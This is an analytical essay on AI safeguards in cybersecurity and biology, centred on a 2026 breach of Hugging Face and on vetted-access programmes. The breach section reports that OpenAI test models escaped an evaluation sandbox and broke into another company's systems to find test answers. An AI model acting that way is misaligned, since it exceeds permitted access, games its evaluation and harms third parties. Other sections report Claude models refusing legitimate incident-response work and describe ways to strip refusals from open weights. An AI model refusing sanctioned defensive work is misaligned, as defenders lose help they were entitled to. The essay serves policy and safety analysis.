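Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter at the start of July 2026. About two weeks later, Hugging Face asked Fable and another Claude model, Opus, to help investigate a break-in, but the models refused much of the work. The security team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards reduced or switched off, so the breach is also evidence of what capable models can do without restrictions.

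### The investigation

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. The timeline's summary, which Schneier reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Most failed, but investigators had to go through all of them to find the ones that worked.

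The security team gave this job to AI agents. According to Hugging Face, the agents reconstructed the order of events, listed traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere, worked out which credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that they did in hours what usually takes days. That estimate compares the agents with an ordinary investigation, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 did better than Opus or Fable would have done if safeguards hadn't blocked the work.

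Hugging Face's disclosure places the refusals at the start of the log analysis, so they seem to have hampered the investigation more than the effort to stop the intruder. Headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) nonetheless suggest that GLM 5.2 helped to repel the attack. The response started late for a different reason. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring detected the intrusion but didn't rate the alerts as serious enough to call in staff.

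A blocked investigation is still a serious problem, because a team can't be sure it has shut an intruder out until it knows which passwords and keys the intruder has taken.

### What blocked the requests

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face did not name the models and blamed "the providers' safety guardrails". In its later timeline, it named Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). "Guardrails" can mean filters or trained-in refusals, and the company doesn't distinguish between them in its public accounts.

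For Fable, the filter is the more likely cause. The July version flagged more benign requests than the launch version, which Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute had already seen reroute routine incident-response work. Hugging Face also used commercial APIs, and Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the customer has turned on the fallback.

The evidence about Opus is thinner. It had its own safeguards, but its safety training could also have made it refuse. Hugging Face could probably tell which it was from its own records, because Anthropic's API handles a classifier's block differently from a refusal the model writes.

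It is also unclear how many of the refusals were mistakes under Anthropic's rules. The rules class log analysis and incident response as benign, but the team also needed to decode the attacker's programs. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Claude models treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Requests to analyze an exploit are harder for a filter to judge, because a full explanation of how it works can also help someone reuse it. Anthropic may have meant to block some of these requests.

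Fable's fallback at the time was an Opus model, so given Opus's refusals, turning on the fallback might not have helped much.

### Whether GLM-5.2 ran as released

Hugging Face seems to have run GLM-5.2 almost as released, without first removing its refusals, so the case can help show whether experts can work with a safety-tuned open-weight model. The company used a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. NVIDIA (2026) had published that copy on 25 June, two weeks before the intrusion, for developers who wanted a ready-made version.

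Quantisation saves memory and can change a model's answers slightly, but it isn't meant to remove refusals. Neither noze nor ZenML mentions retraining. GLM-5.2's own safety tuning was therefore probably still in place, and it didn't stop the team from doing the work.

One reason may be that the tuning was lenient. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, the day before the intrusion began. It found that the model's safeguards allow help with developing exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

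Hugging Face complained that hosted guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". GLM-5.2 may not be able to either, and may help both. The case is good evidence that a model can have some safety tuning and still be useful to an expert, but not that the same tuning would have stopped an attacker. Nemotron's results in the protein-design tests are better evidence that a model can be useful to experts and still stop attackers.

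Somewhat more capable models than GLM-5.2 were available. CAISI puts its cybersecurity ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and its overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Because GLM-5.2 accepted the logs, it was more useful for this investigation than a stronger model that refused a large part of them.

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house, the analysis also sent no credentials to another company. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets in them. The team found the rest after working out how the intruder had disguised its data. Hugging Face couldn't have safely removed the secrets before sending the logs to a hosted model, because it didn't yet know where most of them were.

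This is a stronger argument for a private model than the refusals, because it would apply even if Claude had answered every question. But the company's assurance that no attacker data left its systems can only apply to its work with GLM-5.2. The company had already sent some of the attack material to an outside provider in the requests that Claude refused.

### The intruders were OpenAI models

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The company had been measuring their hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym, and they had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. On 16 July, Hugging Face had not known what had attacked it, and had incorrectly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

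OpenAI had given the models "reduced cyber refusals" and switched off the classifiers that it runs on its released products, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The three sets of models in the case therefore had very different safeguards:

| Models | Part in the case | Trained-in refusals | Provider's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Fable | Refused much of the investigation | Yes | Yes |
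| GLM-5.2 | Did the investigation | Yes, but lenient | None |
| OpenAI's test models | Carried out the intrusion | Reduced | Off |

In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on, was also involved. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected to the tests. The agents were looking for test answers, and a criminal with the same access could have done much more damage.

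Stripping the refusals from an equally capable open-weight model and running it without a filter would produce something close to the models in this test. In a short post, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concludes that the best models will find an exploit wherever one exists if they have no extra guardrails. The break-in shows that a model can get into a well-known company's production systems without a person directing it, but a single case can't prove Willison's broader claim.

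SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is more sceptical. It calls the techniques "mundane" and advises readers to treat claims about dangerously powerful products as marketing until they are independently corroborated. OpenAI's account has since received some corroboration. Hugging Face's own timeline agrees with it in outline, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

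OpenAI also says that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but its record from the preceding weeks is less reassuring. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure and shut that part down. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

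A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop it, but only if staff recognise what is happening. The signatories of the July industry letter reasonably wrote that closed models are not inherently safe. Still, OpenAI could shut down the research model afterwards, encrypt it and cut off its researchers' access, which it could not have done with public weights.

### How far one incident can carry a general claim

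The breach is weak evidence of how often hosted safeguards obstruct defensive work. Hugging Face hasn't said how many requests it sent or how many Claude refused, and "a large part" could mean a third or nearly all of them.

The timeline names hosted models from only one company, Anthropic, and the team used them just after Anthropic had made Fable's filter stricter. Anthropic loosened the filter in September, so it might block fewer of the same logs today. To test this, Hugging Face would have to send the logs to Anthropic, which it has good reason not to do.

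Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because its business is open models and it had the hardware and staff to deploy GLM-5.2 quickly. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a company with less equipment could use a much smaller Qwen model instead. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop computers. Neither gave test results, and a small clinic would probably struggle to set up either option during a break-in.

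Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. In one case, Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan of OpenWorker. These refusals make it less likely that Hugging Face was simply unlucky, and they extend the problem to an OpenAI model. The OpenWorker case is somewhat different, though, because Anthropic did not allow Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the filter may have been working as intended.

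These cases and the refusals in the student competition give defenders good reason to expect some refusals. They don't show that most defensive requests fail or that hosted models are useless to a security team.

### Advice to defenders

Security specialists mostly drew practical lessons from the breach. SANS urges investigators to learn to use local models, and suspects that attackers already use them to get around commercial restrictions. noze adds that an incident plan should name a backup model for when the usual one refuses, and that the team should test the backup in advance. This advice is sound even if refusals are rare, because a team can't choose when one will happen.

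OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged others to apply. The offer came too late for this investigation, because Hugging Face's team was already reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI got in touch. Earlier membership would have given the team another hosted model to try.

### The American argument over Chinese open models

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the case to argue for looser safeguards. Forlini quotes Sacks as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This argument is persuasive for work that GLM-5.2 can do well, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.2 instead. It is much weaker when only the strongest hosted models can do the work, since a refusal may still keep useful help from an attacker.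 In saying "without issue", Sacks also leaves out CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 will help to develop exploits.

Saxe takes the opposite view of the same model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Attackers who used hosted models had to accept that the provider kept logs, which could later expose their methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, they can avoid that risk. The privacy that protected Hugging Face's credentials would protect an attacker's plans just as well, and once the weights are public, no developer can offer that privacy to defenders without also offering it to attackers.

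In August, Z.ai announced a stronger successor, GLM-5.3, and presented it as good news for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

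Z.ai held those weights back for two weeks while it evaluated their safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, although OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. According to the same article, early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be overstated.

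Schneier predicts that the attack would have caused "an international crisis" if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. He also asks why the United States isn't prosecuting OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. In fact, an American company's closed models carried out the attack and a Chinese company's open model helped with the defence, which makes it harder to justify judging a model's danger by its country of origin.

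## Which safeguards remain once the weights are public

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer such as Z.ai can choose which safeguards to build into them, and some last much longer than others. A trained-in refusal lasts until someone makes the effort to remove it. Knowledge the model never learned is much harder to add later, but leaving it out also withholds it from legitimate biologists. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but so far they have mostly only delayed their removal.

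### Refusals and filters after release

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its trained-in refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones. This is close to a consensus view, since more than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

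A filter published beside the weights still protects only the deployers who choose to run it, and their users.

If determined misusers can remove trained-in refusals, the people still restricted are those who use the model as released, such as a virologist with no interest in machine learning or a clinic whose IT department won't install an altered copy from a stranger. An expert could also download an altered copy, but nobody may have checked its quality, and a copy that answers everything lacks the refusals a clinic would want to keep for its patients.

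Most people are not determined to remove a model's safeguards, so trained-in refusals can still work after the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, although it describes the highly motivated few as a concern. Many people also use open-weight models only through a product. Someone using a shop's chatbot can't retrain the model behind it, so a trained-in refusal is as firm for them as it would be in a hosted model. If the shop hasn't added a filter, that refusal is also the only safeguard.

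Once the weights are public, refusals protect against some dangers much better than others. A refusal can stop someone in a crisis from getting instructions for self-harm on impulse. It is unlikely to stop someone who is prepared to spend months growing a pathogen, because removing the refusal would be one of the easier steps. Refusals on advanced virology therefore seem to protect the public least and hinder experts most. They might still discourage a would-be attacker who has not yet put in much effort, though evidence for this would be hard to collect.

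Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that retraining on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, much as the medical training described earlier did.

### gpt-oss and the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the model's training data, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and studied what could happen if those refusals failed. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing deliberately modified versions before release.

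OpenAI used filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, particularly hazardous biology, from the training data for its gpt-oss models. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these safeguards and estimates how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of a skilled and well-funded attacker.

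The researchers concluded that the added risk was small. On average, the worst-case versions scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the worst-case version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had not tried as hard to draw out the rival open models' capabilities, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. They acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

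This conclusion doesn't depend on the refusals. OpenAI assumed that a capable attacker would remove them and asked what the model could do then, so the reassurance came from the model's limited ability and goes out of date as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could get there even if no single release added much. The 2025 finding is weak evidence about the risk from much more capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.

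OpenAI also checked whether having less biology data had made gpt-oss worse at biology. It compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and the two did about equally well on biology. This is good for biologists who use gpt-oss, but it suggests that the cut did little as a safeguard. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the data, though, and half of a large collection may still teach most of a subject.

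The same study contains some incidental evidence on how much refusals hinder experts. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused them. It seldom refused questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and it never refused the cybersecurity exercises. In these tests, OpenAI had targeted the refusals fairly well, although the logs that incident responders work with are messier than the exercises.

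The released model also did well on science and health. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond without tools and 57.6% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These scores can't show how much the safeguards lowered performance, because there is no public version trained without them to compare against.

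### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more thorough kind of data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the data. They aimed to filter out the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

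The full filter worked in two steps.

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including risky and ordinary biology texts that experts had labelled.

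The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. On WMDP-Bio questions that didn't show the answer options together, they scored about as well as random guessing. The researchers took this precaution because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, when guessing should score 25%.

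The filtered models' protection lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

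O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps take little computing, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They suspect that good training material would be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This is plausible, but they did not test how much material an attacker would need. The filtered models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and they measured the models' factual knowledge rather than their ability to plan or carry out an attack.

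The protection fails when the prompt contains the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in the models as released, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and put the summary in the prompt.

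A model with a search tool could find such papers by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the extra help may be limited. How much the model helps depends on how well it can use what it finds. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

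### What missing knowledge costs a biologist

The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* show little about how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to a virologist. The researchers tested ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped with the knowledge they wanted to remove. One sample question from WMDP-Bio is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist needs to know this, but a wrong answer from the model counts as a success for the filter.

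When a model refuses, the biologist can easily tell, and can reword the question or try another model. A model that lacks the knowledge may instead give a wrong answer, which is harder to notice, and explaining the job to the model will not improve the answer.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to guessing on medical exams, without noticeable loss in other subjects. On common health questions, their answers scored about ten times lower for correctness than an unfiltered model's, and four times lower for relevance and coherence.

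The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the filtered ones learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. This weakens Meta's argument that a model needs to see unsafe material to recognise it later, at least for factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues believe the argument holds for behaviour such as toxic language. A developer could therefore train a model to decline questions on the subjects filtered out of its training data. Honest users would get a warning instead of a bad answer, and an attacker who removed the refusal would still have a model that knows little about those subjects.

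Experts can also exploit the gap that weakens data filtering. A virologist who pastes a paper into the prompt may get good answers about it. But this helps only with papers the virologist already has or can find, while a colleague's most useful suggestions are often things the virologist hadn't thought to look up.

More precise filtering should do less damage to neighbouring subjects. When Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, their models lost less ability in biology for the same loss in medicine. This method also suppressed medicine more strongly. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both effects grew with model size, though all of these models were tiny by 2026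 standards.

Data filtering looks less promising for cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, since the two draw on much the same knowledge. An incident responder needs a model that recognises an intruder's commands, and a model could hardly learn to do that from data without attacks.

A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous knowledge but confine it to a small set of parameters, then delete those parameters before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this yields two models from one training run, one with the capability and one without. The developer could then publish the model without the capability and keep the other on its own servers.

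### Safeguards that resist modification

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented TAR, an early and prominent method that trains the model against simulated attempts to undo its protection. The researchers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three fields. The table shows accuracy in percent on multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 25%.

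| Protected field | Other subjects, no protection | Other subjects, with TAR | Hazardous field after retraining, no protection | Hazardous field after retraining, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

The protection was strong in these tests, but the capability loss was also large. Accuracy on subjects unrelated to the protected field fell by an average of 10.6 points. The biosecurity version lost 12.6 points, about 30% of the 42.3 points by which the model had beaten guessing. A safeguard against biological weapons would therefore make the model less accurate for a lawyer or a historian.

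TAR's trade-off was even worse for refusals. The model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. After retraining, it still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-tuned model.

Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that in other researchers' tests, the best methods withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and that methods that lasted longer usually made the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the figure of several hundred steps.

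In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some rises were very small, the smallest being 0.022. In the harshest test on Llama 3.1, the protected models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the unprotected model's.

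One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr-7B, throughout the test. However, the protected Zephyr started with an accuracy of only 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. Zloczower and colleagues explain the general pattern by noting that the developer has to finalise the defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how much effort to put into breaking it.

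*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a newer defence, PATCHER, gives better results without this loss. In the most favorable of three test conditions, it cut successful attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method. After modification in that condition, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety tuning. In the least favorable condition, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. The main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. TAR did worse than ordinary safety tuning in every condition, which is a reason to doubt methods that only their creators have tested so far.

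The most promising recent work again changes the main training run. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) first filters medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The next table gives results for the largest models tested, which have about one billion parameters. The first two columns show how much the model's error on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last shows how much medical text it took for the model to match the unfiltered one on medical research papers.

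| Method | Rise in error, medicine | Rise in error, biology | Text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Removing words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then erasing knowledge after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

DETER withstood about 20 times as much retraining as removing documents alone, and harmed biology performance only slightly more. That makes it much better than TAR for an honest biologist. But the advantage depends on model size, and in the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, DETER harmed biology performance more than any other method.

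Twenty times as much is still only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text used in the main training run. DETER's lead on medical questions over removing words and phrases also disappeared when Glarou and Jaggi retrained the models for longer. DETER's resistance grew with model size, so it may hold up better in larger models, but this should be tested before anyone relies on it.

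Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, conclude that developers need a wider margin of safety for open weights. Safeguards on a hosted model can reduce some of the risk, so a developer should treat an open-weight model as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If a model exceeds that level and the developer can't remove the dangerous knowledge, the remaining option is to keep the weights private. Experts who need the capability would then have to use a hosted service.

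## Whether vetted users should get less restricted models

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can set different limits for different users, so it can give a virologist or an incident responder more help than it gives the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that do this for vetted users. These programmes work fairly well for an established security team that applies before it needs help, but less well for freelancers, small clinics and researchers outside the United States. The approach works poorly for open weights, because a single leaked copy gives everybody the same access.

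### OpenAI's programme for security work

Six months after OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, many defenders still faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak.

Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised security assessments and vulnerability research, and adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security. According to OpenAI, adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only businesses can apply for Red. Applicants may have to prove their identity, describe their organisation and explain their planned work. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and even Red keeps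 some safeguards in place.

The tier also determines which models become less restricted:

| Models | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
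| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A freelance malware analyst can therefore pass OpenAI's checks and still face the standard safeguards on its newest models. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the programme's membership, so the best guide to its size is the April plan for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

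### Anthropic's programmes for security work

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing in April 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose them mainly for the damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

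Most security teams would never qualify on that basis. They have to apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which used to loosen the filters only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

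| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
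| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its business registration details and attests that it protects its accounts properly. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff and show evidence of professional work. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every new Specialized application together with the US government.

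No tier allows mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. Anthropic warns members that filters and the model may still refuse some permitted work. The programme page gives no membership total. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations as of the June announcements, and these move into the Specialized tier.

### Narrower access for biologists

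Joining the Cyber Verification Program doesn't loosen any biology filter. Biologists need the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development. In August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In the same announcement, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats on its ordinary service, but biologists and chemists with those seats could use only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic says that by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, but it doesn't say how many it has admitted.

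OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for useful research. The program is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI checks an applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply, and requires a biological research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A virologist at a large university might pass easily, but one working alone has no institution to vouch for the work.

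This is stricter than the arrangements for security researchers, who can join the lowest tier as individuals. The difference is reasonable if Amodei is right that attackers have a bigger advantage in biology than in software. It also means the experts whom Fable's filters block most have the fewest ways to get an exemption.

### Loosening a filter or training another model

A filter makes it easy to treat users differently. The provider marks an account as approved and applies a more lenient policy to its requests, while the model stays the same, as with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic lets companies assign access to particular workspaces or job roles. OpenAI lets them turn access on for a single request and leaves it off by default. Either provider can cancel access without changing the model.

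Trained-in refusals are part of the weights that every user shares, so making a model refuse one group less often usually means training and running a second model. OpenAI did this in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and, according to OpenAI, can also analyze compiled programs without their source code.

A developer could instead train one model to refuse less when a hidden instruction marks the user as verified. That might work on a hosted service, where only the provider writes the instruction, but anyone who had the weights could write it too.

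OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has the clearest evidence of how much the choice matters. OpenAI wrote a test of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits, and measured how often each set-up complied:

| Set-up | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without those filters | 2.0% |
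| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused 98% of the requests. A company that trains strong refusals into a model can't give experts much more freedom for this kind of work just by switching off its filters.

OpenAI chose requests near the limit of what it would allow anyone, so the figures do not show that Blue members meet refusals in ordinary incident response. One request is for a tool that gets past password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which would also be very useful to a thief. The test measures whether the model responds to a request, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answers work.

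Loosening filters can help more with less extreme requests. In an example from OpenAI, a request for a working exploit is blocked or declined when an ordinary user sends it to GPT-5.5, but a verified user got the exploit, a vulnerable test server and instructions. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the version for verified users declined and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. The default model sometimes refused the first request itself, without the filter blocking it, so verification may change more than the filter, although answers can also vary between attempts.

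A specialised model can be better at some security tasks and worse at others. OpenAI reports that the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. Developers must also test each version for safety and eventually replace it. For example, OpenAI will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

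### Freelancers, small organisations and foreign researchers

Anthropic predicted in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By then, Glasswing had announced places for at most about one in a thousand of them. The newer programmes are much more open. A bug hunter with a passport and a paid account can apply for Defense Access, and a maintainer of free software does not need an employer to apply.

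The remaining gap is in offensive work, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing. A freelance tester therefore has to join or register a firm. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could get Blue or Red, but its later help page limits Red to organisations, with a few exceptions.

Small organisations can also benefit without joining. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a finished patch or alert is less dangerous than one who can steer the model. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, therefore uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access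 into their products. Such products suit a clinic that wants its software patched, but an incident responder needs to ask a series of questions about a log, and a product that hides the model allows little of that.

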